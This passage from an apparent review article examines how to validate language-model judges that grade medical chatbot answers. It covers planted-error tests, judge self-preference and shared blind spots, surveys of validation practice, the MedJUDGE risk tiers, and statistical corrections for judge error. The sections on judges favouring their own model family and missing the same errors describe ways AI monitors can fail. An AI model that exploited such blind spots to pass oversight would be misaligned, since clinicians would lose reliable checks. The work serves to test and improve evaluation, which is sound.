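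So this experiment shows that a subtle planted error can be hard to define, but it does not show that the judge failed when the content changed. The human annotators, a nurse and a psychology graduate, seem to have marked roughly a fifth of the altered concepts as accurate. They may have missed some errors, but other changes may not have been clear errors. For example, if a simulated patient says "my blood pressure runs a bit high", a reader cannot tell whether that means hypertension or prehypertension.

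### Replacing the judge

Researchers can also keep the text the same and change the judge. Dinc and Ardic had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o grade four models' answers to their 40 vascular cases, using the same rubric. The maximum score was 480.

| Model that answered | Score from Claude | Score from GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 455 | 409 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 441 | 446 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 431 | 273 |
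| Llama 3.3 70B | 270 | 301 |

Dinc and Ardic say that both judges separated GPT-4o and Claude from two clearly weaker models, but their figures contradict this. As a judge, Claude put Gemini third, only 10 points behind itself, while the other judge put Gemini last.

The main reason is that Gemini had answered the wrong case 15 times. Dinc and Ardic say Claude gave these answers partial credit for good reasoning, while GPT-4o gave them almost nothing. But Claude gave Gemini 78 of 80 points for following guidelines, so at least 13 of the 15 misplaced answers must have received full marks on that criterion, not partial credit. Advice about a different patient's aneurysm does not follow the guidelines for this one, though Dinc and Ardic consider both approaches defensible. Claude therefore failed what amounted to a planted-error test, although nobody had planted the errors.

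The judges' agreement on individual answers was very low, with an ICC of 0.153, but that figure is less reliable than the totals. The researchers had not kept GPT-4o's scores for individual answers by two of the four models, so they reconstructed them from the totals. Each judge also graded every answer only once, so part of the disagreement may be random.

Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025) reported even lower agreement in *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs*. Three models read answers to simulated mental-health patients and decided whether each answer advised managing at home, seeing a professional, or getting a test or a specialist's opinion. The models' average kappa was 0.118. Most of the disagreement came from one model, a version of Llama, which found advice to manage at home and to see a professional in nearly every answer. The other two, Qwen and OLMo, agreed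 with each other at 0.48 on home management.

These judges were small models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, so 0.118 is a poor guide to how well current judges agree. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, four recent commercial judges agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.65.

Liu and colleagues found that changing the judge reversed one of their results. They compared answers to simply written messages that gave few details with answers to similar but more detailed messages. OLMo judged that the answers to the less detailed messages gave more advice to see a professional, while Qwen judged that they gave less. Both differences were statistically significant. Liu and colleagues recommend using several judges and publishing how well those judges agree.

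### Judges and their own model family

*Research through Evaluation for Large Language Model in Patient-Clinician Communications* (Hao, Holmes and colleagues, 2026) compared two replies to each of 157 messages from prostate cancer patients at the Mayo Clinic, one written by clinical staff and one by a bot based on GPT-4. Three clinicians graded the replies without knowing who wrote them. They preferred the staff's replies for completeness, correctness and clarity, and the bot's for empathy. Hao and colleagues report that GPT-4, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 preferred the bot's replies on all four criteria.

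The researchers suspect that GPT-4 favoured text from its own architecture, but the published scores do not support this well. According to a figure caption, GPT-4 scored the staff higher on average (19.45 out of 20, compared with 17.7 for the bot), which contradicts the main text. The other three judges scored the bot higher by almost identical margins: 1.87 points for GPT-4o, 1.91 for Gemini and 1.93 for Llama. If belonging to the same model family mattered much, GPT-4o's margin should have been larger than the other two.

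All three seem to have favored something the bot's replies had in common. It may have been their style, and was probably not their length, since they averaged 135 words and the staff's averaged 132. But the replies also differed in content. Staff sometimes answered only the most urgent question and asked the patient to call, which a judge could reasonably mark as incomplete. A cleaner test of style would have a model rewrite the staff's replies without changing the advice, then check whether their scores rose.

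*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* comes closer to isolating self-preference, because models from four companies judged the same answers, including their own. GPT-5.5 accepted 86% of its own answers, while the other three judges accepted 70% of them on average. GPT-5.5 was also the most lenient judge of the other models' answers. Adjusting for this leniency reduces the gap from 16 percentage points to 11. The adjusted gap was also 11 points for Gemini, but 4 for Grok and −2 for Claude.

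The four models together showed a statistically significant preference (p = 0.04), although the gap for GPT-5.5 alone could be due to chance. This is the smallest p-value the test could produce, because there are only 24 ways to match four judges with four models. The preference was large enough to affect a ranking. GPT-5.5 ranked second for avoiding overconfident answers when it was the only judge, but third when all four models judged, and it stayed third when any one of them was left out.

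Other experiments found little or no self-preference. In the vascular study, Claude ranked GPT-4o's answers above its own, and GPT-4o ranked Claude's above its own. Ghafouri's judges had a 10-percentage-point lower error detection rate when reviewing runs by agents from their own model family, but the difference disappeared after accounting for the type of error. Rouillard and colleagues' diagnosis jury showed almost no self-preference. Self-preference therefore seems to depend on the model and the task. A developer can avoid most of the risk by not using a model as the only judge of its own answers.

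### The shared-blind-spot argument

Both reviews by Li and colleagues argue that a judge can miss errors in its own model family's answers even when it doesn't favor those answers. A judge and the system it grades may share much of their training text. If that text often gives an outdated dose, the system may recommend the dose and the judge may accept it. A second judge trained on similar text may accept it too. The models would then agree most closely on the errors that none of them detects, and their agreement would look like evidence that the answer is correct.

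There is some evidence that agreement among model judges is a weak guide to whether clinicians would agree with them. In the missing-information study, all four judges accepted 31 of the 50 answers that clinicians also rated. The stricter clinician accepted 74% of those 31, and the more lenient one 84%. The judges may have required answers to express less uncertainty than the clinicians did, so the difference does not establish a gap in knowledge.

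Ghafouri's experiment shows where judges' mistakes overlap. Combining all six judges raised the main measure only from 0.81, for the best single judge, to about 0.85. Within one type of error, however, a majority vote did about as well as it would if the six judges' mistakes were unrelated. For example, the average judge caught 80% of the orders that agents falsely reported as placed, and the majority caught 90%, as expected if at least four of six such judges had to agree. But voting makes detection worse when most judges are more likely to miss an error than to catch it. For values that contradicted the record, the average judge caught 49% and the majority only 35%, again close to the expected 33%.

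The six judges came from three model families, and all three families had trouble with the same type of error. Li and colleagues, in the review of 49 studies, recommend using a judge from a different family than the system it grades, which should reduce self-preference but would not have solved this problem.

The experiments that found no self-preference tested whether a judge treats text differently depending on which model wrote it. They do not refute the argument, which is about the errors a judge can recognize. Ghafouri's errors came from a program, so they were not mistakes the models had made themselves. A direct test would need clinicians to find mistakes in models' own answers, which takes the time these experiments are meant to save. It would then compare how often judges from the same family as the model that made the mistakes, and judges from other families, missed them.

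Passing these tests shows that a judge is consistent, not that it is clinically correct. A judge that treats an outdated dose as correct will approve that dose however the answer is worded, and will still catch a tenfold overdose. Planted errors can reveal this mistake only if someone thinks to plant that particular error.

Using a language model to select the planted errors could make this worse. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) planted false statements in medical answers and had GPT-5.6 Luna check that each one was of the intended type, fitted the text and could plausibly change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. Clinicians also reviewed errors, and their review can remove those that do not matter. But if the model does not recognize that an error is harmful, it may reject that error before a clinician sees it. The test will then leave out the kind of error that other models are also likely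 to miss.

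## What reviews of the literature find about validation practice

Few published studies of medical judges include tests like these. In a review that appeared in April 2026, Chenyu Li and colleagues found that 36 of 49 studies had not tested the judge for any bias. A month later, Lingyao Li and colleagues reviewed 134 studies and concluded that judges often agree with experts moderately or strongly. Both findings can be right, because if 30 of 100 studies check their judge against clinicians and get good results, a reviewer can truthfully report good agreement even though the other 70 judges went unchecked.

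### Two searches of one literature

| | Lingyao Li and colleagues | Chenyu Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Publication dates | January 2023 to February 2026 | January 2020 to 1 January 2026 |
| Databases | PubMed, Scopus, DBLP, OpenAlex, arXiv | MEDLINE, Embase, Scopus, Web of Science, ACM, IEEE Xplore |
| Records found | 541 | 12,379 |
| Studies included | 134 | 33, plus 16 from citations and other sources |
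| Studies with OpenAI judges | 67% | 73% |

Both teams wanted original research in English in which a language model evaluated something in healthcare. Neither required a comparison with clinicians.

Lingyao Li and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for phrases such as "LLM-as-a-judge" and "GPT as a judge", so they would miss a paper that calls its judge an automated grader. Chenyu Li and colleagues started from papers that mentioned both language models and evaluation, then used keywords to cut 11,727 records to 721 before anyone read an abstract. They did not search arXiv, where much of this work appears first, and they found a third of their studies mainly by following citations, which tends to find better-known studies.

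The two reviews are not independent, because at least eight studies appear in both. They also cover somewhat different periods. Of the 134 studies in the larger review, 46 came out in January and February 2026, after the smaller review's cut-off date.

### What the agreement figures cover

Lingyao Li and colleagues summarize three measures, each from a different subset of studies.

| Measure | Studies | Range | Median |
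|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 13 | 0.66–0.96 | 0.83 |
| Cohen's kappa | 10 | 0.59–0.88 | 0.78 |
| Correlation | 13 | 0.40–0.94 | 0.69 |

These figures describe 36 of the 134 studies, or fewer if any study appears twice. The rest may also have validated their judges, and some reported a different measure, as Croxford and colleagues did with the ICC. The reviewers recorded whether each study had compared its judge with experts, but they do not report how many had.

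Results that reach a review are also likely to be better than average. Suppose ten teams test a judge and get kappas from 0.35 to 0.80 in steps of 0.05, with a median of 0.575. If the four teams with the lowest kappas leave them out of their papers, or revise the prompt until the kappa improves, the median of the remaining six is 0.675. Nobody has measured how often this happens with medical judges, so the size of the effect is unknown.

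Selection can also happen within a study, because a summary chart shows only one number from each. The highest correlation, 0.94, is for one of five dimensions of a rubric on psychosocial safety. The range for kappa leaves out the 0.24 that the review cites for altered medical concepts, although that figure, as explained above, makes the judge look worse than it was. For one study listed in the review of 49 studies, a chart could have used either the kappa of 0.79 for checking a patient's age or the 0.32 for checking the body part.

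The measures of agreement cannot be converted into each other without details of each study. A raw agreement of 0.83 corresponds to a kappa of 0.66 if raters use two labels equally often, and to 0.79 if they use five equally often. Lingyao Li and colleagues present one study, with a raw agreement of 0.80 and a kappa of 0.59, as an example of what happens when one label dominates. But two equally used labels would give nearly the same kappa, since (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60.

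Chenyu Li and colleagues combine different measures of agreement into one range for each type of task: 0.82 to 0.93 for structured tasks such as documentation, 0.64 to 0.79 for semi-structured tasks, and 0.47 to 0.71 for complex reasoning. The range for structured tasks includes an intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) and a judge's raw agreement with one radiologist. Its upper end seems to come from a German study in which 93.1% of AI-written documents were usable, a figure that describes the documents rather than a judge's agreement with clinicians. The low end for complex reasoning is MedHELM's ICC of 0.47. Judges probably do agree with clinicians more on structured tasks, as the studies of single tasks suggest, but these ranges cannot show how much more.

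The human ratings behind the figures also vary. *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care* (Yang, Ko and Woo, 2026) reviewed 71 studies in which people rated medical answers from language models. Panels usually had five members or fewer, most often clinicians from a single specialty, and many studies used rubrics the researchers had written themselves. Some researchers defined "accuracy" to include whether an answer followed guidelines and was up to date, while five studies did not define their criteria at all. A judge's agreement with clinicians on accuracy could therefore mean different things in different studies.

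Comparisons between types of judge have the same weakness. Lingyao Li and colleagues note that juries of models are mostly near the top for raw agreement, and take this as support for combining models. The highest figure, 0.96, comes from four models scoring multiple-choice questions based on guidelines, and the lowest, 0.66, from a single model sorting relations between biomedical terms into four classes. Differences in task difficulty could explain the gap. The reviewers say they know of no large controlled study that varied the type of judge while keeping the clinical task the same.

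The median of 0.83 is the middle result of 13 studies, each counted once, whether clinicians checked 500 items or 13,290. It also measures agreement with a reference that may itself be wrong. A hospital should therefore not read it as the chance that its own judge will be right. Lingyao Li and colleagues decline to calculate a pooled estimate for similar reasons. Their discussion gives the upper end of the kappa range as 0.93, but their results give 0.88.

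### What researchers left unchecked

Chenyu Li and colleagues count missing tests. Their main findings for the 49 studies are:

| Check | Studies |
|---|---|
| No human validators | 13 |
| One to four human validators | 21 |
| No bias testing | 36 |
| Test of demographic fairness | 1 |
| Test of stability over time | 0 |
| Judge in production use | 1 |

The 36 studies that used validators had a median of three. That is few, but the number of validators does not show how many texts they read or how many of those texts were bad.

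Some of the counts are uncertain. The supplement lists 12 of the 13 studies counted as having no human validators, but its table records zero validators for only five of them and gives the number as not specified for the other seven. Two of those seven have an agreement figure, so someone may well have checked the judge. The study by Croxford and colleagues also seems to appear twice in the list of 49.

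The count of 13 studies that tested for bias is probably too high. The supplement's breakdown consists of precautions, such as shuffling the order of the answers or hiding which model wrote them. Shuffling stops a preference for the first answer from favouring one system, but it doesn't measure how strong that preference is. Only eight of the 49 studies tested for a specific, named bias.

The review gives the number of studies that examined demographic fairness as one in one place, three in another and none in a third. One of the three studies asked raters whether an answer was biased, which does not test whether the judge is biased. Researchers could test that with the matched patient cases described earlier.

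The reviewers also found no test of whether judges properly account for a patient's circumstances when grading a recommendation. Recommending ibuprofen, for example, may be fine for most people but dangerous for someone with kidney disease. Some judges, including the one tested by Croxford and colleagues, receive the patient's record, but this does not prove that they use it.

The one judge in production belongs to a question-answering system for genetics, and the review's table lists 21 validators for it but no agreement figure. Published studies probably understate how widely organizations use judges, since several software companies sell tools for building them. According to Chenyu Li and colleagues, healthcare users of these tools rarely disclose their validation methods. Nearly all the published evidence comes from stored cases. Lingyao Li and colleagues recommend a silent trial next,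 in which the judge grades real cases as they arrive but clinicians do not see the grades. This would reveal problems with missing records or slow responses without affecting anyone's care.

### How validation ages

Because a validation applies only to the judge tested, it loses much of its value when a supplier withdraws the model. GPT-4o was the most common judge in the larger review, while 17 of the 134 studies used GPT-4o-mini and 11 used GPT-4.1. OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, about two weeks before the end of the period that the review covers. Developers could still use both models through OpenAI's programming interface at that point, but the standard interface stops accepting requests for a model once it reaches what OpenAI's documentation calls shutdown. *Deprecation notice* (2026), a post on the company's developer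 forum, lists several specialized versions of GPT-4o for shutdown on 23 July 2026, as part of a round of withdrawals over three to six months. A hospital whose judge was on such a list would have about that long to validate a replacement.

Four of the 134 studies don't make clear which model did the judging. Of the other 130, 71 used only closed models, which the supplier can change or withdraw. Chenyu Li and colleagues report that 40% of the studies they reviewed did not publish their prompts, so nobody else could rerun those judges exactly, even while the models remain available.

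A model that replaces another as judge needs its own validation, even if it is a better model. In Dinc and Ardic's vascular study, changing the judge moved one model from third place to last. Pakull and colleagues also warn that agreement may vary with the model and the prompt, in an audit that appeared after both reviews had finished their searches. Lingyao Li and colleagues say GPT-5.5 was too recent for their review. Feng and colleagues have since used it as a judge, with poor results.

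A hospital can avoid a forced change of model by running an open one on its own computers, but the validation still goes out of date as guidelines change. A judge working only from the old recommendation will mark the new one as an error. The clinicians' ratings also become outdated. If they approved an answer in 2024 because it followed the guideline of the time, a judge that rejects it today may be right.

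### The MedJUDGE proposal

Chenyu Li and colleagues propose MedJUDGE, a set of requirements that become stricter as the possible harm to patients increases. MedJUDGE divides uses of a judge into three tiers, each with a maximum error rate. The limit applies to the whole evaluation system, which may contain several judges.

| Tier | Effect on patients | Example | Error rate must be below |
|---|---|---|---|
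| A, low risk | None directly | Research and teaching | 30% |
| B, moderate risk | Indirect, and a person must verify the output | Quality checks on clinical documentation | 10% |
| C, high risk | Direct | Triage or medication alerts | 5% |

In every tier, a judge must pass three tests before use. Two are the order and scale tests mentioned earlier, each with a limit of 5% "score variance". The third requires the correlation between score and length to be below 0.2 on texts of controlled quality. In tiers B and C, a judge also cannot be deployed until it has been tested for critical risks, such as demographic bias and failure to tell minor errors from life-threatening ones.

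MedJUDGE also sets requirements for after launch. The hospital must regularly rerun the judge on fixed cases with known answers and investigate if the results move by more than 5%. It must also hold a formal review if people override more than 15% of the judge's verdicts. MedJUDGE tells institutions to set the size of the expert panel by adding clinicians until another one changes the agreement figure by less than 0.05.

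The authors call the thresholds starting points that need testing on clinical tasks, and some are hard to apply as written. "Score variance" could mean the change in the average score or the share of verdicts that change. Under the second reading, a judge could fail because of ordinary randomness. In the Japanese benchmark, about 7% of verdicts changed when the judge graded unchanged criteria a second time. The authors also set no pass mark for demographic bias or for recognizing severe errors, although they consider both critical.

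The 30% limit comes from HealthBench, where agreement between physicians was at most 0.73. Its rationale is that a judge should not add more uncertainty than the roughly 27% disagreement among experts. This treats the rate at which two physicians disagree as if it were the error rate of one. If two physicians err independently and disagree on 27% of verdicts, each is wrong only about 16% of the time, so the limit allows a judge nearly twice as many errors as a physician makes. The limits for tiers B and C are lower, but they are not based on a calculation.

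The paper's main example, by contrast, overstates the risk. Three GPT-4 judges check a discharge summary in turn, one for facts, one for medication safety and one for clarity, and each is wrong 15% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong verdict is 1 − 0.85³ = 0.39. But the paper also assumes that the errors are strongly correlated (0.6), because the judges come from one model family. Correlation lowers the chance of at least one wrong verdict, since correlated errors fall on the same summaries and leave more of the others free of error. The paper says that correlation raises this chance, but its own formula for correlated judges gives about 0.19.

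Correlated errors do make a jury less accurate when it votes on a single question. Under the same assumptions, the majority of three judges would be wrong 11% of the time if their errors were correlated and 6% if they were independent. This supports the recommendation to use judges from different model families, provided their errors are less correlated.

A small panel of clinicians would also struggle to show that a judge meets the stricter limits. If each clinician is right 85% of the time, as in the earlier example, a perfect judge would disagree with a single clinician on 15% of verdicts and appear to fail tier B. It would disagree with the majority of three clinicians on 6% of verdicts and appear to fail tier C. To apply the 5% limit, a hospital would need a reference that is wrong less than 5% of the time, either from a larger panel or from clinicians who check each disputed verdict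 against the record.

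## Methods that get more from few expert ratings

A hospital can estimate what share of a chatbot's answers is acceptable even if the language model judge makes mistakes. The judge grades every answer, clinicians grade a small sample, and the hospital uses the sample to correct the judge's estimate. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) show in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that without this correction, a judge that agrees with experts on 93% of answers can put the share of acceptable answers up to seven percentage points too high or too low.

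### Correcting a pass rate for the judge's errors

Suppose a judge passes 90% of 5,000 answers. Clinicians have checked it on a sample and found that it passes 98% of good answers (its sensitivity) and flags 60% of bad ones (its specificity, which earlier sections call the catch rate). The answers it passes therefore include nearly all the good ones and 40% of the bad ones. If p is the true share of good answers, the share q that the judge passes is

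q = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for p gives the correction:

p = (q + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

p = (0.90 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.98 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.86

So about 14% of the answers are bad, although the judge flagged only 10%. Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is when the test for it is imperfect. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language-model judges.

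The correction can lower or raise the estimated share of good answers. This judge overestimates that share when fewer than 95% of the chatbot's answers are good. Above 95%, it underestimates the share because it flags more good answers than it passes bad ones.

The corrected share is only as reliable as the error rates used to calculate it. If the specificity of 60% comes from 20 bad answers, of which the judge flagged 12, its 95% interval runs from 39% to 78%. Even if the other two figures are exact, the corrected share could then be anywhere from about 78% to 89%. The confidence interval that Lee and colleagues recommend combines the uncertainty in all three figures. The formula also becomes unstable when the judge is poor, because the denominator shrinks. It reaches zero for a judge that passes good and bad answers equally often.

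This method lets the clinicians' sample contain more bad answers than the chatbot normally produces, because the formula uses separate error rates for good and bad answers. A developer could therefore add bad answers left over from earlier tests. But those answers have to be as hard to spot as the chatbot's current mistakes, and planted errors can be easier for judges to catch than real ones. If this judge flagged 80% of planted errors and the developer used that figure, the estimated share of good answers would be 90% instead of 86%.

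### Reusing the error rates for another system

A judge's error rates can differ between chatbots, so using rates measured on one to correct the results for another can be misleading. Suppose the chatbot above is A, and 84% of the answers from another chatbot, B, are good. B's mistakes are subtler, so the judge flags only 40% of its bad answers and passes 92% of its answers overall. Applying the formula to that 92% with A's error rates gives 90%, which makes B appear better than A (86%) although it is worse.

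Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found such a reversal in real data. Two judges graded answers by two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Fiedler measured each judge's quality as sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is the denominator of the correction. On biology questions, one judge's quality was 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's, and the other's was 0.18 and 0.53. Using the same error rates for both models produced a confident estimate that the better model was worse. The corrections worked better on mathematics questions, where the judges treated the two models more alike.

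Fiedler recommends measuring the judge's quality separately for each system before sharing anything across systems. This reduces the saving, because clinicians have to rate answers from every system at least once. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes the judge's error rates in the estimate and can let them vary between groups of outputs. That might help if a judge is accurate on questions about symptoms but not on questions about doses.

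The South African diagnosis study may have a similar problem. Rouillard and colleagues fitted their correction to panel scores for ward doctors and 23 models, then applied it to 3,034 diagnoses by ten of the most current models. Their method replaces a juror's score with the average panel score for diagnoses given the same score by the juror. This average depends on how many of those diagnoses were good. If newer models make fewer mistakes, a low score will more often reflect the jury's harshness than a real fault, and the correction will not raise it enough. The panels could check this by scoring a small random sample of the new diagnoses.

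### Prediction-powered inference

A more general correction, prediction-powered inference, needs no error rates. The judge grades every answer, clinicians grade a random subset, and the developer adds the average gap between them to the judge's overall average:

estimate = judge's average over all answers + average of (clinician − judge) over the subset

Suppose the judge passes 90% of 5,000 answers. In a random subset of 200, it passes 92% and the clinicians pass 88%. The estimate is 0.90 + (0.88 − 0.92) = 0.86, or 86%. The clinicians' ratings alone would have given 88%, but the 200 answers seem slightly more likely to pass than the rest, because the judge passed a larger share of them.

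The method also works for scores from 1 to 5. If a judge gives every answer exactly one point too many, the gap is −1 for every answer in the subset, and the correction removes the error completely. The correction works whatever the judge's bias, provided the subset is random and nobody has adjusted the judge's prompt on the same ratings. However, each new system needs its own subset.

A poor judge can make this plain version worse than the clinicians' average alone, because the judge's random errors add noise. If judge and clinicians spread their scores equally widely and correlate at 0.40, 100 ratings become worth only about 83. The tuned version multiplies the judge's contribution by a weight estimated from the data, which is close to zero for a useless judge. When the judge has graded far more answers than the clinicians, the tuned version multiplies the effective number of clinician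 ratings by

1 / (1 − r²)

where r is the correlation between the judge's and the clinicians' scores for individual answers. With r = 0.69, the median correlation in the review of 134 studies, 100 ratings are worth about 190. With r = 0.40, they are worth about 119, and with r = 0.90, about 530. The review combines different kinds of correlation, so 190 is a rough guide to what a typical published judge offers.

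In the budget for 5,000 answers, ratings from three clinicians cost $20 per answer and the judge costs $250 in total. If the clinicians check 100 answers, adding a judge with a correlation of 0.69 is equivalent to having them rate 91 more, which would cost about $1,800. A judge with a correlation of 0.40 is equivalent to 19 more, which would cost $380, only $130 more than the judge itself.

The next table applies the methods to the judge from the first example, with sensitivity 0.98 and specificity 0.60. Clinicians rate 145 random answers, which would contain about 20 bad ones, and the judge grades all 5,000.

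| Estimate of the share of good answers | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|
| Clinicians' average, ignoring the judge | ±5.6 points |
| Error-rate correction | ±6.4 points |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | ±4.2 points |

With a random sample like this one, the error-rate correction is more precise than the clinicians' average alone only if the correlation is above about 0.71. Here it is 0.67, so ignoring the judge gives a more precise estimate. Fiedler reports that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) also found prediction-powered inference more efficient, with the largest advantage for poor judges.

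Lee and colleagues reduce the margin of the error-rate correction by choosing how many good and bad answers clinicians should rate. They start with about ten of each to get rough error rates, then calculate the best split for the rest. For this judge, a split of about 52 bad and 93 good answers would lower the margin to 5.5 points. But clinicians would have to read about 375 random answers to find 52 bad ones, and simply averaging those 375 ratings would give a smaller margin of 3.5 points. The method is most useful to a developer who already has a stock of rated bad answers.

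Prediction-powered inference helps little when harm is rare. Suppose 2% of answers are harmful, and a fairly good judge catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 10% of the others. Most of its flags would be false alarms, so its correlation with clinicians' ratings would be only 0.35. Combining 100 clinician ratings with the judge's would then estimate how common harmful answers are about as precisely as 114 clinician ratings alone.

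Neither correction can remove the clinicians' own mistakes. If 90% of answers are good and the reference is a single clinician who is right 85% of the time, that clinician will pass only 78% of all answers. Both methods' estimates will then converge on about 78%, however many answers the judge grades.

### Why a judge may at most halve the clinicians' work

Dorner and colleagues prove that for pass-or-fail grades, no unbiased method can give a more precise estimate from a random sample than tuned prediction-powered inference. Their main theorem shows that if the judge grades answers correctly no more often than the model it grades answers correctly, r² cannot exceed 0.5. In that case, using the judge can at most halve the number of expert ratings needed for the same precision.

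A judge that passes every answer illustrates the theorem's condition. If 90% of a chatbot's answers are good, that judge is right 90% of the time without reading them. A real judge that is also right 90% of the time may still be useful, but it makes many errors relative to the small number of bad answers. Even if it caught all ten bad answers in every 100 and wrongly flagged ten good ones, its correlation with the experts would be 0.67, and 100 expert ratings combined with its verdicts would be as informative as 180 expert ratings alone.

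A judge can exceed the limit when grading is easier than answering. The Mayo Clinic's judge could check AIVA's replies against approved guidance, and it agreed with the physicians on 93.4% of them, while only 72.2% of the replies were correct. Collaco and colleagues' counts imply a correlation of 0.84 between the judge's and physicians' ratings, so 100 physician ratings combined with this judge would give about as precise an estimate as 335 physician ratings alone.

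That advantage would shrink as AIVA improved. If 95% of its replies were correct and the judge kept the same error rates, the judge would agree with the physicians on 94.4% of replies, slightly below AIVA's accuracy. The theorem would then apply, and 100 ratings combined with the judge would be about as informative as 165 without it. A judge therefore saves the most expert time on mediocre systems, and developers of very good systems need a better judge or more clinicians.

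In experiments by Dorner and colleagues, the gains were often below the theoretical limit. They had language models grade other models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, and compared GPT-4's choices with experts' on MT-Bench, a chatbot test. With pass-or-fail verdicts, the effective number of ratings more than doubled only when leading models graded Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. These models date from 2024 or earlier, but the theorem concerns the judge's accuracy relative to the model it grades, so it still applies when both improve.

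Dorner and colleagues also tested ways to exceed the limit. Letting the judge give a probability instead of a yes or no raised the gain, though it stayed below two for the strongest models. Dividing the questions into groups and sampling from each rarely raised the gain above two. Giving the judge an easier task is more promising, for instance by supplying a clinician's case-specific rubric. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model it grades, the limit rises from two to four.

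### Testing whether a judge can replace a clinician

Those corrections estimate how good a chatbot is. In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror present a test of whether a judge's individual labels can replace a human rater's. They recommend using at least three human raters and 50 to 100 texts.

Suppose three clinicians and a judge have each labelled 100 answers. The test first leaves out clinician A and checks, for each answer, whether the judge or A agrees more closely with the other two clinicians. If they tie on 80 answers, the judge does better on 8 and A does better on 12, then the judge does at least as well as A on 88% of answers, and A does at least as well as the judge on 92%.

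The judge wins this comparison if its share is significantly higher than A's share minus an allowance, which Calderon and colleagues set at 20 percentage points for experts. Here the judge is 4 points behind, which is significantly less than 20, so it wins, although it would lose with an allowance of 10 points. The test repeats the comparison for clinicians B and C, with a stricter significance threshold because there are several comparisons. To pass, the judge has to win at least half of them.

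The allowance is larger for experts than for students (15 points) or casual online workers (10 points) because replacing experts with the judge saves more time and money. This seems the wrong way round for medicine, because expensive experts tend to do the work where mistakes matter most. The authors say researchers may choose a smaller allowance and should consider the consequences of errors.

With the standard allowance of 20 percentage points, a judge can pass the test without reading the answers. Suppose 10 of 100 answers are bad and the three clinicians agree on all 100. A judge that rates every answer as good ties with each clinician on 90 answers and loses on 10. It is 10 points behind each clinician, which is significantly less than the allowance, so it counts as beating all three under the test.

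Calderon and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and offer a version that gives each label equal total weight. The judge that passes everything would then be 50 points behind and fail. But the ten bad answers now carry half the weight, so the 100 answers provide about as much information as 36 equally weighted ones. A hospital that cares about bad answers should use the weighted version and will need a larger sample.

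The paper's ten data sets include one medical example, in which students graded photographs of skin lesions. All the models that could process images passed on colour features, such as a bluish glow, but did poorly on asymmetry and irregular borders. This is another reason to test each criterion separately.

A variant of the test suits a hospital with only one available expert. It compares how closely the judge and several less qualified people, such as junior doctors, match the expert. Hospitals often have to choose between these two options, because the expert would not be grading everything. But a judge can pass because the junior doctors are poor graders, so the hospital should also report how closely they matched the expert.

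### Writing rubrics once

Clinicians can also write rubrics, which a judge can apply to every later version of a system. When Shah and colleagues tried this with Hyperscribe, 20 clinicians spent 919 hours on rubrics for 823 cases. Reading one version's notes would have taken almost 700 hours, so by the second version the rubrics would have taken less clinician time than reading the notes.

Each clinician read the case, compared three to five AI-written notes, chose the best and the worst, and wrote a rubric of weighted criteria, typically five. The study used 1,646 of the 5,797 rubrics, two for each case.

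With these rubrics, the median gap between the best and the worst note was 83 percentage points. This gap overstates how well a new rubric would work, because the researchers had already removed rubrics that failed to separate the two notes. The stability of the scores is better evidence. When the judge scored the same note again with the same clinician's rubric, the median difference was zero.

Shah and colleagues also had OpenAI's o3 write a rubric for each case. For each case, they then ranked each version's ten notes by each rubric and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau.

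| Versions of Hyperscribe | Two clinicians' rubrics | A clinician's and o3's rubric |
|---|---|---|
| First four | 0.47 to 0.57 | 0.34 to 0.44 |
| Last three | 0.38 to 0.43 | 0.42 to 0.46 |

On the last three versions, o3's rubrics agreed with the clinicians' rubrics about as well as those agreed with each other. This is partly because the notes had improved, leaving fewer clear differences for the clinicians' rubrics to agree on.

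The model-written rubrics' agreement with the clinicians' rubrics rose slightly, probably because the newer notes differed in ways that happened to bring the two sets of rankings closer together. A further change in the notes could reverse that. Shah and colleagues argue from the rise that the model-written rubrics must also have improved, but o3 wrote only one rubric per case, so the same rubrics apparently graded all seven versions and could not have improved.

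The comparison also provides limited evidence about clinicians' judgment, because a language model applied every rubric and no clinician ranked the ten notes directly. A tau of 0.42 means that two rubrics put roughly 71% of pairs of notes in the same order when that model did the scoring. Model-written rubrics may well be good enough for detecting when a new version has become worse, and the researchers propose using them for this alongside clinicians' rubrics. The study does not show that model-written rubrics contain the points a clinician would consider essential for safety.

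### Sending disputed answers to clinicians

If several judges grade every answer, a hospital can have clinicians read only the answers the judges disagree on. Clinicians find many more bad answers per hour this way than by reading at random, but they don't see the answers that all the judges got wrong.

Suppose two judges grade 5,000 answers with the following results. In practice, nobody knows the last column in advance.

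| Verdicts | Answers | Bad answers among them |
|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 4,300 | 172 (4%) |
| They disagree | 400 | 160 (40%) |
| Both flag | 300 | 240 (80%) |
| Total | 5,000 | 572 (11.4%) |

Clinicians who read the 400 disputed answers find 160 bad ones. If the hospital trusts the judges wherever they agree, it adds the 300 answers that both flagged and concludes that 460 answers, or 9.2%, are bad. That count misses 172 bad answers that both judges passed and includes 60 good ones that both flagged, and reading the disputed answers more carefully would not reveal either mistake.

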